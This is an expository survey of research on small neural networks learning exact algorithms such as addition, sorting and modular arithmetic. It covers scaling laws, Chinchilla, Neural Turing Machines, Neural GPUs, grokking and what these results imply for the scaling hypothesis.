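# Whether small models can learn algorithms, and what this implies for the scaling hypothesis

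## Algorithms, small models and the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the view that a neural network's abilities come mainly from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training, and much less from clever design. Since 2020 it has supplied much of the argument for building ever larger language models. Over roughly the same period, researchers have also trained very small networks, a few with under a hundred adjustable numbers, to carry out algorithms. An algorithm is an exact procedure, such as addition or sorting, whose rules fix the right answer for every input. If a tiny network can learn to add, what do the billions of adjustable numbers in a large one contribute? The answer depends largely on what "learning an algorithm" means and on which version of the scaling hypothesis is at issue.

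### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The parameters start out random. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as one number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and changes them all slightly. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

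A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the network has stored them, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the loss on those. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, collected about 23 billion tokens of web text and set 660 million aside for testing. A token is a word or a piece of a word; their vocabulary had 50,257. A language model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

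Most language models are transformers, which have three main parts. The embedding replaces each token with a vector of d numbers. Attention moves information along the text: each position assigns weights to the positions before it and adds up information from their vectors using those weights. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feedforward network together make one layer, and a model stacks several layers.

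For a transformer of the standard shape, Kaplan and colleagues count 4d² parameters per layer for attention and 8d² for the feedforward part. The embedding adds d parameters for every entry in the vocabulary and d for every position in the input. In small models, most of the parameters are in the embedding. A two-layer transformer with d = 128, one of the shapes in their experiments, has about 393,000 parameters in its layers and 6.6 million in its embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts because the trends were cleaner without them. Other researchers include them, so two "small" models with the same reported size may differ a lot.

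### Three tests, tried on addition

Schoolbook addition is a short algorithm. It works from right to left, adding the two digits in each column and any carry, writing down the last digit of the result, and passing any new carry to the next column. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2) are enough to add numbers of any length, whereas a table of finished answers needs a million entries for all pairs of numbers up to three digits long and 10²⁰ for all pairs up to ten digits long.

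Three tests help to decide whether a network has learned the procedure: whether it answers correctly on unseen inputs of the training size, whether it stays correct on inputs longer than any in training (length generalization), and whether someone who examines the weights can find a mechanism that does the adding.

A lookup table of 250 worked sums fails all of these. It can answer 417 + 385 only if that pair is among the 250, it has no entries for longer numbers, and anyone inspecting it would find only a list, with no step that adds or carries.

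A network could have three copies of the column rule wired in a row, one each for units, tens and hundreds. It would correctly add all million pairs of three-digit numbers, including those not in its training data, and an inspector could find the carry passing from copy to copy. But it could not add four-digit numbers, because it would have no copy of the rule for the fourth digit. This fixed-length adder passes on unseen inputs and on mechanism but fails on length. It has a correct circuit for a finite problem, and whether that counts as "knowing addition" is partly a matter of taste.

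Some networks do work on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a recurrent network, which reads symbols one at a time and updates an internal state, to track whether a stream has contained an odd or even number of 1s. The network trained only on short streams but was still correct at 10,000 symbols, the longest length tested.

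Even very long test inputs can fail to reveal a network's errors. When two numbers are added, a column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits sum to nine, which happens in one column out of ten when the digits are random. A random test will almost never include a carry that runs through twenty columns in a row, so a network that mishandles such carries can still get a perfect score.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for sorting in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 integers, varying only the random starting weights, and all the models reached perfect accuracy at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The models that needed both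 attention layers could also sort much longer lists almost without error, unlike those that needed only one. Even at short lengths, the weaker mechanism could not sort runs of consecutive integers, which are rare in random lists of 16 but increasingly hard to avoid as the lists grow and the numbers in them get closer together. Looking inside the models thus explained a failure that the ordinary accuracy score did not reveal. The more elaborate mechanism does not always do better, however, since Gatmiry and colleagues saw the reverse pattern on the task of finding the smallest number in a list.

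The network in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) passes all three tests most completely. It is a small controller that operates on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one, moves to another cell and updates its internal state. For decimal addition, it trained on 250 traces of an expert program adding numbers of at most three digits, and it then made no errors on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The test numbers included random ones and ones made of a single repeated digit. The researchers then extracted a discrete set of rules from the weights and proved that these rules match the expert's algorithm. The exactness of the neural controllers themselves depends on further assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

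This result relied on outside help. The grid supplies the memory, and the traces show every symbol the expert wrote and every move it made, though never its internal state. The transformer in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) also had help, though less. It has 280 learnable parameters and evaluates Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) of any length. Its parameters "snap" to readable values after training on expressions nested one or two levels deep. However, its designers gave it a position code that marks how deep each operation sits, and working out that depth is a fair part of the task.

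### Representable, learnable, retained

A small network may fail at an algorithm for three different reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that performs the task. Such a setting may exist, but training may not find it. Or training may find it, or begin to, and then lose it while the network learns other things.

Representing an algorithm can take surprisingly few parameters. One of the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained has 4,335 parameters, and from controllers of this kind they extracted a universal interpreter, a set of rules for running any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) from its description. A few thousand parameters can therefore represent the control rules for any computation, given an unbounded grid to write on. This makes it hard to argue that exact algorithms inherently need large models, although a network without external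 memory faces tighter limits.

Even when a model has weights that would carry out an algorithm, training may not find them. In the sorting experiment, the architecture, its size and the data were the same in every run, but only some runs found weights that sort long lists. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learning method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, however many it receives. Papazov and colleagues chose step-by-step traces for this reason. Gold's theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions, so it does not rule out learning addition from question-and-answer pairs, but no theorem guarantees that training will succeed at this either. Training sometimes finds the general rule only long after the model has fitted the examples, a delay known as grokking.

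When a network learns more than one task, training on one can erase what it learned about another. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed a rare task into a stream of common ones. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task each time it appeared, but updates for the common tasks erased the gain before the next appearance. Wider networks kept the gain and built on it. The narrow networks were large enough to learn the rare task if it was the only one. A network trained only to add has no other tasks to interfere with its learning, so results from tiny specialized models may not carry over to general ones.

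### From the bitter lesson to Chinchilla

The case for scale began as an argument from history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and phonemes, and computer vision researchers abandoned most hand-designed features. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first in each field but later held back progress.

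Sutton wanted machines that find the algorithms themselves and "discover like we can". By that standard, an adder with hand-set weights is irrelevant, and one found by gradient descent is a small success for learning but hardly one for massive computation. The controller on its grid falls somewhere between the two, as do many of the best-performing small models.

A year later the argument acquired numbers. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that the loss follows a power law. With ample data,

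L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of data and of compute, while the proportions of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered. The regularity is impressive and the exponent is small: halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve but noted that it "must flatten out eventually", since ordinary text is never fully predictable.

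In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen discusses the link from loss to ability. The essay was a response to GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input although it had been trained only to predict text. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data.

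The essay uses arithmetic as an example. A network can probably memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space that a real addition procedure would take, so memorizing takes less space when there is little data. But the network cannot memorize every sum on the internet, so with enough data the simplest model that still predicts well "just is arithmetic". On this account, scale forces a network to replace memorization with the algorithm. Small models can test this idea because the change depends on the amount of data relative to the room for memorizing, and neither has to be large in absolute terms.

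### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks despite being a quarter of the size, which showed that parameter count alone had been a poor measure of scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the advice to scale parameters and tokens equally and found it robust.

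Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part of text that nobody could foresee. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a network of limited size, and B/D^b the penalty for limited training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fit them poorly. The original paper had rounded the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions, and the fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had used. The table shows both sets of constants, with the original exponents unrounded, and the loss each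 set predicts for two model sizes trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters | 2.196 | 2.250 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters | 1.921 | 1.974 |

With the refit constants, the size penalty is 0.357 at 1 billion parameters and 0.081 at 70 billion, and the data penalty is 0.075 for both. Increasing the parameters 70-fold therefore lowers the loss by about 0.28, which raises the typical probability of the right next token from 10.5% to 13.9%. With the data fixed, making the model even larger could lower the loss by at most another 0.081. The formula also predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, slightly worse than Chinchilla's, as it should.

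These figures don't show whether either model can add. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up very little of that text, so an ability that people care about can have almost no effect on the average. Branwen gives the example of a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she", whose loss would be less than 0.02 bits per character lower than that of a model that guesses.

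### The weak form, the strong form and what would refute them

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the hypothesis along this line. Their weak form says that test loss falls as a power law of the compute spent on training. Their strong form says that new cognitive abilities emerge, unexpectedly, as the loss falls. (Branwen uses "weak" for something else, the view he attributes to DeepMind that researchers must still invent the right algorithms module by module and then scale each one.)

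Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak form falsifiable but dull, because few people would care about loss curves that had no connection with ability. The strong form is more interesting, but they argue that it cannot be falsified as it stands, because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks some skill, a defender can always say that the skill will appear at the next size. Branwen concedes that the hypothesis does not make these predictions. He writes "I don't know" about what larger models would learn, and adds that nobody else seemed to know either.

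A 2023 analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that apparent jumps in the arithmetic ability of GPT models disappeared when the answers were scored differently. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit that becomes 60%, and at 99% it becomes 90%. Steady improvement per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump if only perfect answers count.

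The criticism is sound against the strong form as Branwen put it, but the vagueness can be fixed. Someone could predict that models below a certain loss will add twenty-digit numbers without outside tools, and then test them. If loss kept falling as predicted but models failed to gain a set of abilities specified in advance, that would count against the strong form.

A loss that levels off well above the predicted curve while parameters and data both keep growing would count against the weak form. Leveling off near E would not, since the Chinchilla formula predicts it. The forecast must also be precise enough to be proved wrong, and often it isn't. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and compared curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit did. When the curves were extended to much larger scales, their estimates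 of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of the spread comes from sloppy fitting, which better methods can remove. Still, a new model's loss would have to fall outside the whole range of curves that fit the earlier data, because missing one of them refutes very little.

A tiny network that adds perfectly is consistent with both forms of the scaling hypothesis, which describe what happens when models grow and do not imply that small models must fail. People often attach a stronger claim to them, that scale is the main source of ability and that some particular skill cannot be learned without it. A single small model that learns the skill refutes the second part of this claim for that skill. The first part is harder to test because it concerns models that must learn thousands of skills at once from the same data.

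## 2014 to 2021: first attempts to train networks on algorithms

Early work on learning algorithms mostly used recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose learned gates control what the internal state keeps and discards. An LSTM can read inputs of any length, but its state has a fixed size and it does a fixed amount of computation per symbol. Most of the designs that followed tried to get around one of these limits.

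### Reading programs with a plain LSTM

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million parameters to read short Python programs and write what each would print. The network started with no information about what the characters meant, so it had to learn from examples that "+" means addition and that 7 follows 6.

Making the programs gradually harder, a method known as curriculum learning, sometimes worked worse than training on hard programs from the start. It worked better when the researchers mixed in programs of random difficulty. They suspected that a network trained only on short numbers spreads them over its whole memory, and must rearrange what it has stored to fit another digit. With the mixed curriculum, the network added pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

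That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is the accuracy on single characters, and the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits even where the network had got them wrong. The share of entirely correct answers would be lower, about 90% for ten digits if errors were independent. The test numbers were also no longer than the training numbers.

The network's mistakes on programs suggest it was partly estimating. For 13 × 9201 it gave 119,533 instead of 119,613, and for 5997 − 738 it gave 5,229 instead of 5,259. Both answers have the right length, opening digits and last digit, but are wrong in the middle. Zaremba and Sutskever did not know how much the network relied on memorization, and pointed out that a network could score well by memorizing two-digit sums and ignoring the carries between them.

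### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave the network a separate memory, a table of 128 rows with 20 numbers in each. A small network called the controller decides where to read and write. An ordinary computer reads exactly one address at a time, which doesn't suit gradient descent, since a slight change to the weights either has no effect or jumps to a different address. The Neural Turing Machine instead gives every row i a weight w(i), with the weights adding up to 1, and reads the weighted average

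r = Σ w(i) M(i)

where M(i) is the content of row i. A slight change to the parameters now changes r slightly, so training can gradually adjust where the controller reads. Writing works in a similar way. The controller can look for a row by its content or move to a neighboring row, and a longer table needs no extra parameters.

The simplest test was copying. During training, the Neural Turing Machine saw up to 20 random eight-bit patterns and had to reproduce them from memory. Its smallest version had 17,162 parameters, against 1.35 million for the LSTM that Graves and colleagues used for comparison. The LSTM deteriorated rapidly beyond length 20, while the Neural Turing Machine copied 50 patterns with very few mistakes. At 120 it made a few small errors and a larger one, writing one pattern twice, which pushed all the later ones back a place.

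The researchers watched where the controller read and wrote, and could describe its method as a short program: write each pattern to the next row, return to the first row, then read the rows in order. This was early evidence of how a network performed a task as well as how well it scored, though the method still made some errors.

Other tasks went less well. A version trained to repeat a sequence up to ten times could continue past ten, but it did not keep count and produced the end marker after every further repetition. For sorting, the network received 20 patterns with numerical priorities and had to output the top 16 in order. The version with the simplest controller needed about 508,000 parameters. The network appeared to calculate a row from each priority, write the pattern there and read down the table. This method suits priorities spread evenly over a known range, as they were in training,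 but if priorities were closely bunched, the network would presumably write several patterns to the same row.

### The Neural GPU and its lucky seeds

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, too many for a network that does a fixed amount of work per digit. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network whose work also grows as n². It places the whole input on a grid and updates every cell at once from the cells around it. For an input of n symbols, it repeats the update n times with the same weights. Each of its two layers has three filters of 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 weights, for a total of about 31,000 parameters.

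They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The table shows the percentage of additions in which every bit of the answer was right, with two other recurrent networks for comparison. The LSTM had about 200,000 parameters.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
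| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error, while the LSTM could not fit the 20-bit training examples. But Kaiser and Sutskever had trained 729 models for each result, varying the settings and the random seed, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports a larger set of multiplication runs, with models trained on 20 bits and tested on 200. Only 28 of 7,290 runs had an error below 1%, compared with 58 when the researchers added random noise to the gradient.

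Even this success rate depended on two training techniques. The network moved on to longer numbers only after it had learned shorter ones. It also started with six separate sets of weights, used in rotation, and a growing penalty on their differences gradually merged them into one. Without the separate sets, the model had trouble fitting the multiplication examples at all. Even with both techniques, it failed to learn decimal multiplication.

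In 2016 Sutskever and Zaremba, by then at OpenAI, examined the Neural GPU's errors with Eric Price in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. Their models added more than 99% of long random numbers correctly but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places, a weakness that random tests tend to miss. They also trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and measured how long a carry each could handle before it was wrong more than half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the seeds, at least 33 for about 5.5%, and 112 for the best. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

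A model that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could also multiply 2 by 2, but got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Price and colleagues concluded that such models had not learned the "true algorithm".

Price and colleagues also found early evidence that scale helps. Across 13 tasks, the share of runs that generalized to longer inputs rose from 41% with 24 filters to 53% with 128, but did not rise further with 256. The 24-filter network was already large enough to represent binary multiplication, and they suspected that the extra filters made training easier. A better curriculum could partly substitute for size. Even a 512-filter model did not generalize on decimal multiplication without one, but a 128-filter model did if it first learned to multiply in base 2 and then in base 4.

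In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) showed that a better design could also make training more reliable. They simplified the network, made it easier for information to move sideways, and replaced its smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear ones. All five of their models got nearly every bit right when multiplying 200-bit numbers. But at 2,000 bits the best model still got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong, and most models made occasional mistakes even on short inputs.

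### Showing the network every step

Another approach was to train on the steps of the procedure as well as the answers. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) describes a system built around an LSTM with two layers of 256 cells, roughly a million parameters. It was trained on execution traces. A trace for addition lists each action in order: add this column, write this digit, mark the carry, move the pointers left. At each step, the network reads only the digits under its pointers on a scratch pad and chooses which subprogram to run next.

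After training on adding numbers of 1 to 20 digits, the network made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Sorting was harder. The network learned bubble sort, which sweeps repeatedly along a list and swaps neighbors that are out of order, from 1,216 traces of sorting lists with 2 to 20 entries. On lists longer than about 60 entries, its pointers began to move the wrong number of steps. A plain LSTM failed on lists longer than 25 entries.

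On addition, though, the plain LSTM did surprisingly well when Reed and de Freitas lined up the two numbers, lowest digits first, and had it write each digit of the answer as soon as it read the matching pair. It generalized to just over 2,000 digits. When it had to read both numbers in full before answering, it barely generalized beyond 5 digits. With the digits lined up, the network only has to remember a carry, so much of the difficulty had been in matching up the right digits.

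Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that networks like these also pick up irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. They rewrote the traces so that the addition program finishes one column and then calls itself on the rest, with its internal state reset to zero. Only a limited number of situations can then arise in each call. Cai and colleagues could check all of them and so prove that a trained network was correct for numbers of any length. The drawback is that someone must already know the algorithm and write out its steps.

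### Solving harder problems by running longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, went back to training on problems and answers alone. Their network first converts the problem x into a grid of features, p(x). A block of four layers, r, then updates every position from its neighbors, and the network applies this same block m times before the final layers, h, read off the answer:

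answer = h(r(r(… r(p(x)) …)))

The researchers kept m, the number of times the block runs, fixed while training on easy problems and raised it for hard ones. The layer sizes they give imply that the smallest of these networks has about 200,000 parameters, regardless of m. An ordinary network with ten separate blocks of the same size would have about 1.8 million.

Reusing the weights helps in two ways. First, the network can repeat the block more times when a problem needs more work, whereas a network trained with 44 separate layers has no further layers to run. Second, because every pass uses the same weights, training cannot specialize the third pass for one task and the seventh for another, so it favors an operation that makes progress whenever the network applies it.

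The smallest network computed prefix sums, which meant that for each position in a string of bits it had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. It trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits. With ten passes, it got 31% of 40-bit strings entirely right, against 25% for an ordinary network of equal depth. With more passes, its accuracy rose above 90%, while ordinary networks never exceeded 53%, even with hundreds of layers. Both kinds scored over 99% on new 32-bit strings, so a test at the training length would not have shown the difference.

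Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes, counting an answer as correct only if the whole path was right. Networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more passes. The chess networks were much bigger, at about 9.6 million parameters. They trained on 600,000 easier puzzles and improved only modestly on harder ones when run for longer. Chess is also a less clear test, because a puzzle that people find difficult may not need more computation.

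The networks' intermediate answers looked like the steps of an algorithm. The prefix-sum network settled the bits from first to last, and a maze network marked two routes from the start before dropping the wrong one. But training on prefix sums was unreliable, and the researchers kept only the models that fitted the training examples perfectly.

### Overthinking

In one of the maze examples, the answer was right for two passes and then a few pixels changed. This deterioration became serious over much longer runs, and *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls it overthinking. The original design received the problem only at the start, so errors could build up over many passes until the information about the problem was in effect lost. The network could also learn behavior tied to a particular pass, which did not help when it ran for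 more passes than in training.

Bansal and colleagues fed the original problem back into the network at every pass. During training, they also often started the network from a partly finished answer produced by a random number of passes, so that it could not learn to depend on the number of passes. Networks trained this way on 32-bit strings solved over 97% of 512-bit strings, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes with both changes and 83% with only the first. At 201 × 201, a network running for 2,000 passes solved 74 of 100 mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

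The improved networks also settled on an answer and stayed there. When the researchers replaced a network's working state on one maze with its state from another, the network recovered and solved the first maze. Training of this kind remains an open problem. *DART* (2026) attributes this to wrong solutions vastly outnumbering right ones.

### Why advocates of scale looked elsewhere

By 2021, small networks had learned several algorithms that worked on inputs much longer than those in training, but almost always with a structure suited to the task. The Neural Turing Machine could step through its memory row by row, as copying requires. The Neural GPU ran for enough steps to multiply, and the networks trained on execution traces had pointers and a scratch pad laid out for column addition. To people persuaded by Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, these structures looked like the built-in knowledge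 he had warned against.

These results gave researchers some reason to doubt that training networks on single algorithms was a good first step toward general ability. The original Neural GPU learned to multiply binary numbers but failed with decimal ones, and execution traces can only teach an algorithm that someone already knows. Each new task might therefore need a new design or a new set of demonstrations, while a language model could learn many skills from ordinary text with one architecture.

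The criticism applies more to traces and scratch pads than to reused weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues used nearly the same design for bit strings, mazes and chess, and repeating a block assumes little about these problems except that working in steps helps. It also lets a network use extra computation to get better answers, which is what Sutton wanted from a general method. Researchers returned to reusing weights in 2025 and 2026 with tiny recursive networks for puzzles.

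## From 2021: grokking, or generalization long after memorization

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI reported that an ordinary small transformer, with no scratch pad or looped block, could memorize part of an arithmetic table, fail on the rest for a long time, and then get almost all of the rest right. They called this grokking. The network's parameter count did not change, so an increase in size cannot explain the improvement.

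### Filling in half a table

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 = 13. Division reverses multiplication. Since 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1, dividing 1 by 2 gives 49.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters on equations of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. Division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible equations. They trained the network on half of these and tested it on the other half.

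The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the equations held out of training, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

That run was an extreme case. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the parameters small, to bring out the delay. Most of their runs used weight decay and lasted 100,000 steps. It more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other training methods they tried. The delay was long mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize, and it shrank when the network trained on more of the table.

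Networks could make up for missing data with much more training. One table showed the result of performing two rearrangements of five objects, one after the other. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of that table, removing another 1% of the table raised the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% down to 25% would therefore make training roughly five to eight times longer.

The network failed to generalize on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the training examples but did not learn the rule within the 100,000 steps, even when given 95% of the table. Yet it did learn a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. All these experiments used one size of network, so they don't show whether a larger one would have learned the polynomial.

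Grokking passes the test of unseen inputs. The test of longer inputs does not apply, because the table has only 97 symbols and no inputs exist outside it. As for the mechanism, Power and colleagues saw the numbers arranged in a circle in the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and other researchers later worked out the trigonometric algorithm behind such circles.

### Two solutions in one network

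A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Its last layer gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the further the right answer's logit is above the others, the higher its probability. Larger weights usually produce larger gaps. Weight decay pushes the other way by adding a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

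where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built their explanation on this balance in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They assume that the network contains two circuits, one that stores the training answers and one that computes the rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. If the rule circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. If it also forms more slowly, the network will memorize first and generalize later.

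The rule circuit should be more efficient when there is plenty of data. The memorizing circuit must store each new training example, so it needs a larger norm to reach the same logits, while the rule already covers the new example. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. This is close to Branwen's argument that with enough data the simplest model of arithmetic is arithmetic itself, but researchers can test this version on a single processor.

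Varma and colleagues tested whether memorizing more data requires larger weights, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 sums. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and found that these networks needed larger weight norms as the data grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

They also predicted that grokking could run backwards. They trained a network on the whole table until it made no errors, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the sums left out fell almost to zero. The drop occurred at the same amount of data regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory required. So a network can lose an algorithm even when it has no other task to learn and sees no new examples, because memorizing has become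 the more efficient way to fit the smaller training set.

The theory also allowed for another outcome near the critical size, but did not require it. The two circuits might both contribute to the network's output, and accuracy would then rise late and only to a middling level. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, one of which ended at 83% accuracy.

The account does not explain why the rule circuit forms more slowly. It also depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their most famous run. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete, but they suspect that gradient descent has a similar, weaker effect even without weight decay.

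### Do the weights have to shrink?

An earlier explanation considers only the overall size of the weights, or their norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) held the norm fixed at different values, trained the network as well as they could at each, and plotted the losses. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, lowest in a narrow middle range.

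A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches zero training loss somewhere to the right of that range. After that, the training examples hardly change the weights, and only weight decay keeps moving them. It shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀ at a rate γ, so the time to reach the good range, at norm w_c, is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. This held for modular addition across a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay. It held less well for a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, which generalized sooner than predicted when weight decay was very weak.

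Liu and colleagues also induced grokking in one task and nearly eliminated it in another. Digit recognition does not normally show a delay, but one appeared when they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and started with enlarged weights. On modular addition, the delay almost disappeared when they held the weight norm at 80% of its usual starting value throughout training.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned this idea into a forecast. With η for the learning rate (the size of each training step), λ for weight decay and V for the squared norm, their formula is

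delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the value of V when the network has memorized the training data, and V* is the value at which it generalizes. The constant κ corrects for the use of AdamW, a standard training method, and is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. If V* were a tenth of V_mem and η were 0.001, the delay would be about 4,800 steps with λ = 1 and about 48,000 with λ = 0.1.

They set the constants from one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 other runs, where it varied by a factor of up to 41. The average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between runs with identical settings. That is good accuracy for such a simple formula, but it needs a new measurement of κ for each architecture, and the evidence comes only from small algorithmic tasks.

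Truong and colleagues also froze the norm at the moment of memorization in some runs and removed weight decay at that point in others. None of these six runs generalized, while all three untouched runs did. This is consistent with the Omnigrok result, in which a fixed norm made the delay disappear, because Liu and colleagues had fixed the norm at a low value from the start, whereas here it was stuck at the high value that goes with memorizing.

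### Rounding errors

Grokking can happen without a shrinking weight norm. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) asked why networks trained without weight decay often never generalize. They found that once a network gets every training example right, most of each update scales up all the logits together, which lowers the loss without changing any answers.

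Rounding eventually stops the learning, sometimes before accuracy on the unseen sums has begun to rise. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's logit exceeds another by about 17, rounding removes the smaller term from the total. Once all the other terms are lost this way, the program calculates a loss of exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient.

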